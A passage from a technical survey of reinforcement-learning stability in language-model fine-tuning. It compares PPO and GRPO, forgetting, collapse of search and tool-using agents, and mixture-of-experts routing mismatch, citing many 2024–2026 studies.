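Ahmadian and colleagues report that the plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 points, although the win rates in their table give gaps of 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3. Where the gap was largest, PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 39.1 for the plain policy gradient and 60.6 for the leave-one-out method. Something probably went wrong with that PPO run, so the gap is partly due to a poor baseline. The win rates also come from the checkpoint with the highest test reward, which would hide any decline later in training.

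### Which ingredients go missing

The clearest loss is the bootstrapped value network. GRPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE do without one, so the deadly triad cannot form.

Language models also explore without added random moves, by sampling tokens from their own probabilities during training. A tiny change in scores therefore only slightly changes how often they pick each token, and can't cause policy churn by reversing a greedy choice. The text they try is also usually at least plausible.

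Pretraining has the same benefit outside text. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) pretrained a 103-million-parameter agent to imitate 9,875 hours of human play in the video game Bleeding Edge. The agent had to cross an island to one of three launch pads. Before any RL, it reached one in 56% of attempts, while random exploration never did. After fine-tuning on 300 good examples, it succeeded in 89%. They then used plain REINFORCE to teach it to prefer one pad, citing the finding that clipping rarely matters. However, they made only 600 updates, all to the last layer, so the pretrained policy was not the only limit on the damage RL could do.

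Reinforcement learning on a pretrained language model also doesn't start from random features. PPO's clipping failed in game agents when their small networks came to represent different states in nearly the same way. A pretrained language model already represents different contexts differently, so training would have to undo that structure before clipping failed for the same reason. Pretraining doesn't guarantee that the structure will last.

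Other possible sources of instability remain after pretraining. Language models are still commonly trained with Adam, and pretraining alone does not rule out cliffs in the reward surface. The argument that training is safe from these failures depends on updates staying small in practice.

### Staying close to the starting model

Newer experiments suggest that RL tends to keep a model near its starting point even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, comparing GRPO without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning on example answers across dozens of hyperparameter settings. Under GRPO, accuracy on the new task rose while scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only by losing older skills.

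Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that RL reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose a model answers a question with A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and both A and B are correct. Dropping C and keeping the proportions of the other two gives 62.5% and 37.5%, at a KL divergence of 0.22 from the starting policy. This is the closest policy that is always right. Training on a supervised dataset in which every answer happens to be B would move the model to a divergence of 1.20. They prove that, with a right-or-wrong reward, the policy gradient converges to the closest fully correct policy. The proof assumes a convex set of possible policies, which neural networks don't generally provide, so it helps interpret the experiments on language models but doesn't guarantee the result for them.

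The experiments fit the explanation fairly well. Divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. A version of RL that learned only from the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO. A method that also learned from wrong answers, but took all its answers from outside sources, behaved like supervised training. The reduced forgetting therefore came from training on the model's own samples. In the image classifier, supervised training on the set of correct labels closest to the starting model forgot even less than RL did.

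In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for the Llama models on an instruction-following task. Supervised training also caused much less forgetting when the researchers regenerated its example answers from the current model at the start of each epoch, so the samples need not always come from the latest version of the model.

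Chen and colleagues also built a toy model in which the advantage depends on the starting policy. When the policy was a single bell curve, the RL-style objective lost more of its overlap with old knowledge than the supervised one (0.70 against 0.64). When the policy had one curve for old knowledge and another for the new task, the RL-style objective left the old curve largely intact, while the supervised one lost 0.12. They consider the second case closer to a real language model. If so, the breadth of what a model has learned helps protect it from forgetting.

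Forgetting and collapse are different failures, since a model could keep its old skills while its reward on the new task drops sharply. These results support the narrower claim that RL on fresh samples does little damage to a model's old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study RL on off-policy data, where critics of the optimistic view expect problems.

### How much the weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported a related finding that at first looked even more reassuring. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, they compared public models before and after RL and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. The figure was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, despite its thousands of updates. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Training on data close to the model's own output mattered far more than the KL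 penalty, which had little effect. A run with the penalty left 69.8% of weights unchanged, and a run with neither the penalty nor gradient clipping left 68.8% unchanged.

Much of this apparent lack of change comes from rounding. The models store weights in bfloat16, a compact number format in which a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001. A typical learning rate in these runs is 0.000001, so many updates are too small to change the stored weight. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in the more precise float32 format, performance was identical, but the weights no longer appeared unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a stricter test for change and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL. When they raised the learning rate, most of those weights changed too. RL's changes are therefore not confined to a small part of the network,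 though many of them are very small.

The location of the larger changes is more informative. Zhu and colleagues compared five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms, and found that the changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict. The changes also tended to avoid the weights that contribute most to the directions in which each layer most amplifies its input. To test the cause, the researchers scrambled the weights of two layers in another model without changing its outputs. The overlap between runs fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. This is good evidence that the structure left by pretraining influences which weights the updates change.

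The steering may also prevent collapse, but this is less certain. The most direct evidence comes from a comparison of two methods that train small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. LoRA initializes these matrices without regard to the layer's strongest directions, while PiSSA builds them from those directions. At the same higher learning rates, PiSSA often collapsed early and LoRA was more stable. The runs lasted only 200 steps, and the two methods differ in more than direction, so the result is only suggestive.

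### Short runs, learned rewards and weak starting models

One objection is that the 2024 tests were easy. The Pythia runs were short, and every run used a KL penalty, which Ahmadian and colleagues considered crucial for keeping the text coherent. They did not examine what happens when a policy exploits errors in a learned reward model. A stable run under these conditions is weak evidence that a long run without the penalty would also be stable.

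He, Qu and colleagues (2025) partly answer this in *JustRL*. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics with GRPO, using a program to check the answers and no KL penalty or entropy bonus. They kept the settings fixed for 4,380 steps in one run and 3,440 in the other. At four updates per step, the longer run made about 17,500 updates, many more than the Pythia runs but far fewer than an Atari agent gets. That model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 28% to 58%. Neither run collapsed, and entropy showed no lasting drift in the longer one.

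The reply is limited because He and colleagues tested two models that had already learned to reason from the outputs of larger models, and the task was to give a single answer to a mathematics problem. They kept clipping, in a looser form that lets a good token become 28% more likely instead of 20%, so their runs don't show that it is unnecessary. The stability also depended on the recipe, since adding an explicit penalty for long answers, or a more forgiving answer checker, reduced exploration and hurt performance even with a strong starting model.

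The view can also be tested on weaker starting models. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) used PPO on five models of 70 to 410 million parameters, each with three kinds of text, in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*. They measured fluency by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is. PPO improved on the starting model when perplexity was below 20 and the reward distinguished good text from bad. Size was a poor guide to fluency. On simple stories, for example, a SmolLM2 model with 135 million parameters had a perplexity of 7.0, against 13.5 for a Pythia model with 162 million.

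But a fluent start may be necessary for RL to be useful without being what keeps it stable. Haque and colleagues found that errors in the reward model could drive a policy trained with PPO into incoherent text despite the KL penalty. They then limited extreme rewards, skipped batches with very large probability ratios, and restored earlier weights after numerical errors. With these safeguards, all 15 combinations trained stably, including one whose starting model was not fluent, with a perplexity of 115.

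### Value networks in long reasoning

The optimistic view faces a more serious problem when PPO keeps its value network and answers become long. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a few dozen examples of reasoning at length before answering, then trained it on competition problems using standard PPO with no KL penalty. Its answers quickly became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

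The researchers traced the shortening to the common shortcut of starting the value network as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. As a value network, it therefore predicts more reward as the answer gets longer, even when the answer hasn't improved. If the prediction rises by 0.01 with every token and $\lambda = 0.95$, these false gains add about 0.20 to the advantage of a token near the start of a long answer, but only 0.08 to that of a token ten places from the end. Training then favours early tokens over late ones, and the answers get shorter.

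Long responses cause a second problem, because the final reward reaches a token $n$ places earlier with a weight of only $\lambda^n$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, this weight is 0.006 for a token 100 places back and practically zero for one 1,000 places back. The value network's targets for early tokens then consist almost entirely of its own later predictions, so training again relies on bootstrapping.

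Yuan and colleagues trained the value network on answers from the frozen starting policy before RL began, then used $\lambda = 1$ for the value network and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy. With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, standard PPO scored 5.6% on the competition problems, GRPO 35.8% and the corrected PPO 41.9%. With the value network trained beforehand, the answers no longer collapsed in length. This is strong evidence that a badly prepared value network caused the failure, since the same pretrained policy trained well once the researchers had corrected the value network.

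The result also qualifies the 2024 finding about noise. With the value network at $\lambda = 1$, the policy scored 41.9% at $\lambda = 0.99$ and 29.4% at $\lambda = 1$. Some noise reduction was worth the bias it introduced, perhaps because noise builds up over more tokens in a long answer.

PPO with a sound value network did better than GRPO, which has no value network, so leaving the network out lowers performance. Defenders of the optimistic view can still reply that GRPO avoids the problem, and its score supports them. Yuan and colleagues also observed that a stronger starting policy makes a well-matched value network more important, because a few bad updates can destroy reasoning habits that took effort to build. Pretraining therefore doesn't protect the policy from a faulty training signal. Similar damage may explain the PPO baseline's very short answers in 2024, although nobody has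 tested this.

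## The view that the old failures return in long and interactive training

Critics of the optimistic view accept that language models trained smoothly in 2024, but attribute this to mild conditions. In the tests of Ahmadian and colleagues, models gave a single answer to each prompt and trained for a few hundred steps, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If those conditions kept training stable, the failures of game agents should return as developers move away from them.

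### What changed after 2024

Many developers have since weakened or dropped the KL penalty. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained without the penalty, following a suggestion by Yu and colleagues that removing it can improve performance. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, kept the penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, one fortieth of the *DeepSeekMath* value.

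Runs such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's also became much longer and made more updates per batch, so the later updates on each batch used older samples. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of older samples on search agents, which are language models that answer questions by querying a search engine and reading the results. They raised the number of updates per batch from 2 to 32. Scores generally fell for Qwen3-8B but did not consistently fall for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two models also used different formats for their search calls, so the difference may not come from the models themselves.

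Tool use is probably the biggest change. A search agent alternates between its own text and passages it did not write, and its reward may depend on a series of decisions. When Zhao and colleagues raised the maximum number of searches from 4 to 32, in both training and testing, three of four training methods scored about 5% lower. They interpret this as instability in long tasks. But their questions rarely need more than eight searches, so there was little to gain from the higher limit.

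### Three phases in the collapse of search agents

Deng and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions at 3 and 7 billion parameters, to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. They used GRPO with five answers per question, allowed up to three turns, and rewarded only the final answer. In all four runs, reward rose and then fell to zero within 300 steps.

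In their main example, the likelihood of correct answers stalled early while reward rose. Between steps 60 and 120, the likelihood declined slowly, but reward kept rising and gradients looked normal. After about step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply, gradients exploded and reward fell. A developer watching only reward and gradient size would have had little warning of the collapse.

Entropy rose slowly and then surged before the collapse, so the policy did not fail by narrowing its range of outputs. Answer length and the share of valid searches stayed nearly constant, which rules out longer answers or extra searches as the cause. Late in the process, the models began to produce random, meaningless tokens.

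These runs made two updates per batch, as the 2024 tests did, and collapsed within about 600 updates. Long training and old samples are therefore poor explanations for why these runs failed when the earlier ones did not. Tool use, the weaker KL penalty and the different reward remain possible explanations.

### How pushing down wrong answers lowers right ones

When an answer opens with a good search query and goes wrong only later, GRPO lowers the probability of the query along with the rest of the answer. Suppose two of five answers are right, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.2 and each wrong one about −0.8. If one right answer and all three wrong ones open with the same good query, their advantages add up to about −1.2, and training makes that query less likely.

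The answers need not be identical for this to happen. Take a token $a$ that follows text $x$ in a right answer, and a token $b$ that follows text $y$ in a wrong one. If only the last layer of the network changes, an update on the wrong token alters the log-probability of the right one by about

$$\Delta\log\pi(a\mid x)\approx\eta\,\hat A\,\big[(e_a-\pi_x)\cdot(e_b-\pi_y)\big]\,\big[\phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)\big]$$

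Here $e_a$ is a list with 1 for token $a$ and 0 for every other token, $\pi_x$ is the list of the model's probabilities after $x$, and $\phi$ stands for the features, as in the analysis of PPO. The advantage $\hat A$ is negative for a wrong answer, so the right token loses probability if both bracketed products are positive. The first product is large when both answers use the same token and the model is unsure of it, and the second is large when the model represents the two texts similarly.

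The loss can therefore cause further loss. If the shared token has a probability of 90% in both places and a single alternative has the rest, the first product is 0.02. At 50%, the product is 0.5, which is 25 times as large. A confident model gets only small pushes, as the optimists argue, but the pushes grow as its confidence falls.

Deng and colleagues call a stalled or falling likelihood of right answers "lazy likelihood displacement" and prove that it worsens as similar, low-probability wrong answers accumulate. Their measurements fit the theory. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers opened with a search that found the same documents as a right answer. These opening searches also lost likelihood faster than the actions that followed them. In a more direct test, the researchers updated the model once on a single question, measured how the likelihood of its right answers changed, and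 restored the weights before trying the next question. Between steps 120 and 140, right answers became less likely for more than half of the questions, even though the update was meant to make them more likely. The sample was small, with at most 50 questions.

The proposed fix adds a penalty when an action in an average or better answer loses likelihood. An action is everything the model writes in one turn. If $\Delta_k$ is the fall in the log-probability of its $k$-th token since the previous policy, the penalty for that action is

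$$\mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_k\Delta_k>0\Big]\sum_k\max(0,\Delta_k)$$

The penalty applies only when the action as a whole has become less likely, and it counts only the tokens whose probability fell. In a 3-billion-parameter model, training without the penalty collapsed around step 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it throughout the 500 steps shown. With the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 48.0% on seven question sets, compared with 35.0% for the best checkpoint before collapse in an ordinary GRPO run.

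This is good evidence that the collapse requires correct answers to become less likely. It is weaker evidence about why they become less likely, because the penalty would counteract the decline whatever its cause. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) instead attributes such collapses to a sharp decline in the probability ratios between the current and old policies. Its method penalises that drift directly and gains 10.6 points over Search-R1, an earlier search agent. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including numerical errors and sparse rewards, and warns that the penalty of Deng and colleagues may limit exploration.

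Deng and colleagues report that PPO stays relatively stable in comparable search training. This may be because its value network can give a good opening query more credit than the mistakes that follow. If so, the search-agent collapse differs from the deadly triad, which requires a value network.

The behavior of search agents can also narrow without training collapsing. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), agents trained with plain GRPO made fewer and fewer searches and settled on shortcuts. When the reward also covered the evidence they gathered and cited, the number of searches dipped at first and then kept rising.

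### Interference between mathematics problems

Nguyen and colleagues found a less visible kind of damage. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a Llama model, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on about 40,000 mathematics problems for 500 steps. Single-attempt accuracy rose, but the chance of getting at least one right answer in $k$ attempts, called pass@k, fell at large $k$ in 10 of 12 cases across the three models and four benchmarks. On the Minerva benchmark, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, while its pass@256 fell from 66.9% to 60.7%.

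A model can still occasionally solve a problem that drops out of reach in this sense. If the chance of a right answer per attempt falls from 1% to 0.1%, pass@256 falls from 92% to 23%, although single-attempt accuracy barely changes.

The explanation resembles the one for search agents but applies across problems. For a small learning rate, an update on answer $y$ to problem $x$ changes another answer $y'$ to problem $x'$ by

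$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

Rewarding one answer therefore makes another less likely if their gradients point in opposing directions. To measure this, Nguyen and colleagues saved four answers per problem from the base model and tracked how updates changed their log-probabilities. The changes grew larger during training, and correct answers became less likely. The decline in correct answers is the more informative result, because they could have gained probability even though the base model's answers as a whole were almost bound to lose it as the policy moved away from that model.

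Training tends to favor problems the model already solves, because they supply more correct samples, while a problem whose sampled answers are all wrong provides no training signal. The Qwen models initially solved problems either in code or in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, and the models gradually stopped using code, even though code had been more accurate on Minerva.

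Nguyen and colleagues then trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and added a penalty for forgetting the base model's answers. The 7-billion-parameter model's pass@256 on Minerva rose to 71.7%, above the base model's, and its single-attempt accuracy was 30.4%. Measured interference also fell. Because the method changed the training data and added a penalty, the result does not show how much of the gain came from reducing interference.

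*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a toy example with easy and hard prompts to show how interference between them can make optimising pass@k lower single-attempt accuracy. Interference also occurs outside mathematics. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), RL on one domain degraded performance on domains trained earlier, which qualifies Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that RL does little damage to old skills.

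### Policy churn in language models

Interference and policy churn both occur because all inputs share the same weights, so an update on one batch also affects inputs outside it. Churn in game agents is the share of states in which the preferred action changes, whereas Nguyen and colleagues measured changes in the probability of whole answers. The preferred token may stay the same after a large change in probability, and it can change after a tiny one if two tokens were nearly tied.

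The trends also differ. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (Park, 2026) used ten Atari games to track the share of recent states in which an agent's preferred action changed. That share started high and fell as training settled, whereas interference in the language models grew. Part of that growth may come from the measure itself, since Nguyen and colleagues kept testing the base model's old answers. As those answers become less likely, their log-probabilities become more sensitive to any change in the model's scores.

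No study appears to have measured churn in a language model directly, by counting how many preferred tokens on prompts outside the batch change after one update. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) measures how a single GRPO update shifts each token's probability, but on the answers used for that update. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) swaps tokens between a base model and its RL-trained version, which tests the change accumulated over a whole run.

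Other researchers have compared what different checkpoints can solve. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that earlier checkpoints had solved between 6.4% and 56.1% of the questions that the final model got wrong, across both supervised training and RL. In *Agentic-OPD* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter search agent was trained for 500 steps, with a checkpoint saved every 5 steps. The final checkpoint solved 2,808 tasks, but 4,553 tasks were each solved by at least three of the 100 checkpoints.

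Some of these gaps come from chance rather than forgetting. Suppose the evaluation samples answers at random and a model solves a task one time in ten throughout training. At least three of 100 checkpoints will almost certainly solve it, but the final checkpoint will probably fail. Separating chance from real change would require testing each checkpoint repeatedly.

### Whether similar failures share a cause

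The search-agent collapse looks much like the feature-rank collapse that Moalla and colleagues found in PPO. In both cases, clipping was in place, entropy was high at the end, and updates spread between inputs that the network represented similarly. But the representations may have been similar for different reasons. In the game agents, the network lost its ability to tell states apart. Right and wrong search answers resemble each other partly because they contain the same queries, so even a healthy network would represent them similarly. Testing whether the penalty on feature change that rescued PPO also rescues a search agent would help distinguish these explanations.

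The limits of clipping are stronger evidence of a shared cause. Nguyen and colleagues found that, in language models, violations of the clipping range stayed stable on the training batch but grew steadily on answers outside it. Clipping had the same weakness in the PPO agents. But the language models' single-attempt accuracy kept rising, so this weakness alone does not produce a collapse.

The closest match with game agents comes from training without an answer key. In *M-GRPO*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a method that samples several answers and rewards those that agree with the majority. The model helps set its own target, much as a bootstrapping value network does. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 61.5% to 79.2% at the best checkpoint, then fell to 47.5% by the end of training. Sampling more answers only delayed the decline.

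Bai and colleagues stabilised training by letting a slow-moving copy of the model supply a quarter of the votes. They also filtered out answers with unusually low entropy, and the final model reached 79.75%. The copy plays a similar role to the target network in DQN. An old type of failure seems to return here because the model helps produce the targets it learns from. This loop does not arise when a program checks answers against a fixed key.

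### Small models and faulty setups

These collapses mostly involve models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The models in the experiments of Deng, Nguyen, Bai and their colleagues all had 8 billion or fewer, while the far larger DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved over a much longer run. But larger models do not reliably avoid these problems. The PPO run that Yuan and colleagues saw collapse used a 32-billion-parameter model, and Nguyen and colleagues found that pass@k tended to shrink more in larger models. Published successes are also a biased sample, because the published record mostly leaves such failures out, as Verma (2026) points out in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed runs on a few processors.

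Another reply is that the setups were faulty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis*, describe faults in large training runs on Huawei hardware, including badly synchronised weights, numerical errors and poor KL settings. Some become visible only after long training, when they can easily be mistaken for a failure of the algorithm. Such faults can appear even on a simple task. *Defeating the trainer-generator* describes an attempt to teach a small Qwen3 model to give shorter answers, which should take only a handful of steps but did not converge with the default number format. Deng and colleagues generated answers with software separate from their training software, so training-inference mismatch may have contributed to their collapses too. They reply that mismatch would not explain why PPO stays stable.

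The data can also be faulty. Zhao and colleagues found that a widely used 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacked documents needed for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, presumably from memory or by guessing. For 866 questions it was right in some attempts and wrong in others, so training on nearly 10% of the set could reward lucky guesses instead of good searches. Adding the missing documents raised scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between training methods. Deng and colleagues used the same 2018 copy, but their main example came from a question set that Zhao and colleagues did not check.

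Better data does not necessarily prevent collapse. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept training at about 700 steps and varied how often the questions repeated. With 9,000 questions used five times or 15,000 used three times, at least one of the four methods collapsed in the second half of training. With 45,000 questions used once, two of the methods trained more smoothly. Reusing data also harms training in game agents, but they train again on the same recorded actions, while the search agents wrote new answers to the repeated questions each time.

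## The view that language models fail in ways of their own

The optimists and their critics both start from the failures of game agents and disagree about how many of those failures language models share. A third view is that this comparison leads developers to expect failures that many language-model runs cannot have, such as diverging value estimates in a run without a value network, and to overlook failures that come from tools, model architecture and the structure of text.

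### Control tokens that leak into ordinary text

A model that uses tools needs control tokens to mark where a tool call begins and where its own turn ends. These tokens belong to the same vocabulary as its words. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, found that RL can cause a model to produce these tokens in text where they don't belong.

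Two small Qwen models were trained with GRPO for 300 steps on 300 multi-step tasks, with a KL coefficient of 0.0001. A model received a reward only if it completed the whole interaction correctly. At first the Qwen2.5 model kept tool calls and ordinary replies separate, but then fragments of tool-call markup appeared in its replies. By the end, most of its outputs contained only the marker that opens a tool call, followed by the marker that ends the turn. Reward dropped suddenly and the KL divergence jumped.

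The model could still use tools in another format after RL. On a second benchmark, which has its own format for tool calls, it averaged 26.0% before RL and 24.8% after. When the researchers ran that benchmark in the format used for training, the average fell from 31.6% to zero, so the collapse was tied to the training format. But the model completed no multi-step tasks in the benchmark's own format, either before or after RL, so the comparison only shows that the model could still do simpler tool use.

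Supervised training on correct tool calls helped, but its effect depended on the model and on when it was done. The table gives average scores on held-out tasks at the end of training.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| RL only | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Supervised training, then RL | 17.3 | 0.0 |
| RL alternating with supervised training on failed tasks | 20.0 | 23.3 |

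Supervised training before RL steadied the Qwen2.5 model. The Qwen3 model, also given supervised training first, did better initially than with RL alone but later collapsed. Hao and colleagues blame a mismatch in the prompts. Qwen3's prompt format includes an empty reasoning block when its reasoning mode is off. The RL prompts had this block, but the supervised examples did not. The mismatch may explain the delayed collapse, but not the low score after RL alone, which involved no supervised examples.

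The evidence that control tokens cause the collapse is also indirect. These tokens became more frequent as performance fell, but no remedy acted on them alone. Repeating the training tasks may also have contributed. If the batch size of 60 means 60 tasks, training went through the same 300 tasks about 60 times, far more often than in the search-agent runs that collapsed on repeated questions.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) gives a different explanation for declining tool use. In its main experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to solve mathematics problems with code. Accuracy rose and then fell below that of a model without tools. The model called the tool about as often as before, but fewer of its calls ran successfully. The paper adds up the credit that GRPO gives to all the tokens in tool calls and finds that

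$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar m^{+}-\bar m^{-}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the number of turns, $N$ the number of tokens, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward across turns, and $\bar m^{+}$ and $\bar m^{-}$ the average number of tool tokens per turn in right and wrong answers. Suppose three quarters of the turns come from right answers, with 30 tool tokens each, and the rest come from wrong answers, with 50 each. The advantages are 0.58 for right answers and −1.73 for wrong ones. For every four turns, tool tokens receive about 52 units of positive credit and 87 of negative credit, even though most answers are right. Failed calls make this worse because the model tends to try again, which adds tool calls to answers that end up wrong.

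This explanation fits a gradual decline in the quality of tool calls better than it fits the collapse in Hao and colleagues' experiment, where the marker that opens a call became more common.

A game agent trained on whole-episode rewards without a value network could have the same kind of misplaced credit. A game agent could also narrow to a single useless move. But a joystick move is valid whatever came before it, so a game agent has no markup to corrupt and no second format in which it could retain its skill.

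### Contexts that tool outputs create

Tools also put text into the context that the model did not write. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, reports that PPO and GRPO are generally stable when a model answers in one turn but often become unstable over several. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) suggests a reason. The post argues that tool outputs lead the model into contexts where the reference model gives its chosen tokens little probability, and that the variance of the gradient estimate grows there:

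$$\text{Var}[\hat g]\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right)^2\right]$$

As training goes on, more of the data comes from these contexts. If the average squared ratio is 1.1 in plain text and 5 after a tool output, raising the share of post-tool contexts from 10% to 40% raises the overall average from about 1.5 to 2.7, even though the average within each kind of context stays the same.

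In a small experiment, Microsoft found that the most extreme 5% of log-ratios grew steadily after tool outputs but stayed level or fell in plain text. Average loss, reward and entropy remained stable over the same period. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth, which is good evidence that tool outputs caused it. But the post gives almost no numbers, and the experiment was too short to show that the growth leads to collapse.

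The formula also fits PPO poorly, because PPO's ratio divides by the probability under the policy that generated the sample, not under the reference model. A token can be rare under the reference model and still have a PPO ratio close to 1. Its low reference probability affects the KL penalty more directly.

In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) link unlikely tokens to training collapse. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model to solve mathematics problems by running code. Training was smooth with one turn per problem, but with several turns, gradients repeatedly exploded and performance collapsed. In an example they traced, the model's own tokens had high probabilities in the first turn, but unlikely tokens appeared in the second and third, and the fourth was nonsense. Each turn became part of the input to the next, so the model moved further from familiar text.

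Clipping does not fully protect against such tokens. Suppose the model sampled a token in a wrong answer with probability 0.01%, and updates on other samples have since raised that to 0.1%, giving a ratio of 10. PPO's clip applies only to tokens whose probability has already moved far enough in the desired direction. This token's probability has risen when it should fall, so the clip does not apply, and the push to lower it is ten times as strong as it would be at a ratio of 1.

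To fix this, the researchers discarded every answer containing a turn with neither complete code nor a final answer. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition reached 50.5%, compared with 20.8% for the best checkpoint of ordinary multi-turn training. Filtering out unlikely tokens directly reached only 23.3%, and filtering out large ratios only 26.3%, so the unlikely tokens may be only part of the problem. Discarding whole answers also avoids penalizing their good early turns for a later failure.

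A game agent trained from random weights has no familiar text to drift away from, and the game engine always generates its states. An agent pretrained on human play, like the one Jelley and colleagues built, could have the same problem if RL took it into situations that human players had rarely reached.

### Biased objectives in mixture-of-experts models

The router in a mixture-of-experts model picks the highest-scoring sub-networks, or experts, for each token, so a rounding error can change the choice when two scores are nearly tied. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices made by the generation and training software for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. About 10% of the routers chose differently, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*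 (2025) reports that each update also changed about 10% of the active experts for the same answer.

This resembles policy churn in game agents. Language models avoid churn at the output by sampling their tokens, but routing reintroduces a greedy choice inside the network.

Developers can record the experts used during generation and reuse them in training. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls this the most important change for stable RL that is specific to mixture-of-experts models. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* proposes clipping the probability ratio of a whole answer instead of each token, and reports that this makes reuse unnecessary. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out a drawback of reuse, which is that experts the training router would have chosen receive no gradient if generation did not use them.

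Routing helps to explain why the two programs disagree, but not why the disagreement grows during training, since developers copy the same weights to both at every step. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, attribute the growth to a flaw in the training objective. If token $t$ should contribute $Y_t$ to the objective $J$ but receives a weight $\varphi_t$ other than 1, training maximises

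$$J' = J + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t Y_t(\varphi_t-1)\right]$$

The second term rewards something that nobody intended. Dong and colleagues call optimizing this term "objective-level hacking", by analogy with reward hacking, though it can happen even when the answer checker works correctly.

They tested the idea on the same kind of 30-billion-parameter model, with four updates per batch. When they clipped whole answers, the gap between the programs did not grow abnormally. They then changed the weight of tokens with a probability below 10%. Weights of 1.2, 2 and 3 all made the gap grow, faster at higher weights, and irreversibly reduced the model's performance. Random noise of a similar size, with weights that averaged 1, had no such effect, so even a small bias can start the failure if it is consistent.

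The word "hacking" may be too strong. Ignoring the unlikely tokens also widened the gap, even though it reverses the sign of the extra term. The experiments are stronger evidence that biased weights widen the gap than that the model is maximizing a particular hidden reward.

Ordinary clipping can introduce such a bias because it gives some tokens a weight of zero. The gap grew faster when clipping limited the increase in a good token's probability to 20% than when the limit was 24% or 28%, even though the 20% limit clipped less than 0.4% of tokens at the steps reported. But Zheng and colleagues found clipping essential with several updates per batch. These results can both hold if a run needs some limit on its updates but limiting each token separately has side effects.

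The mixture-of-experts architecture seems to amplify this failure rather than cause it. Over the same number of updates, the gap rose by 88% in the mixture-of-experts model and by 2% in a 7-billion-parameter dense model, which has no router, though the two models also differed in size and training data. A game agent that uses the same program to act and learn has no such gap, but one with a router and separate programs for acting and learning might develop the same problem.

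### Penalties on length

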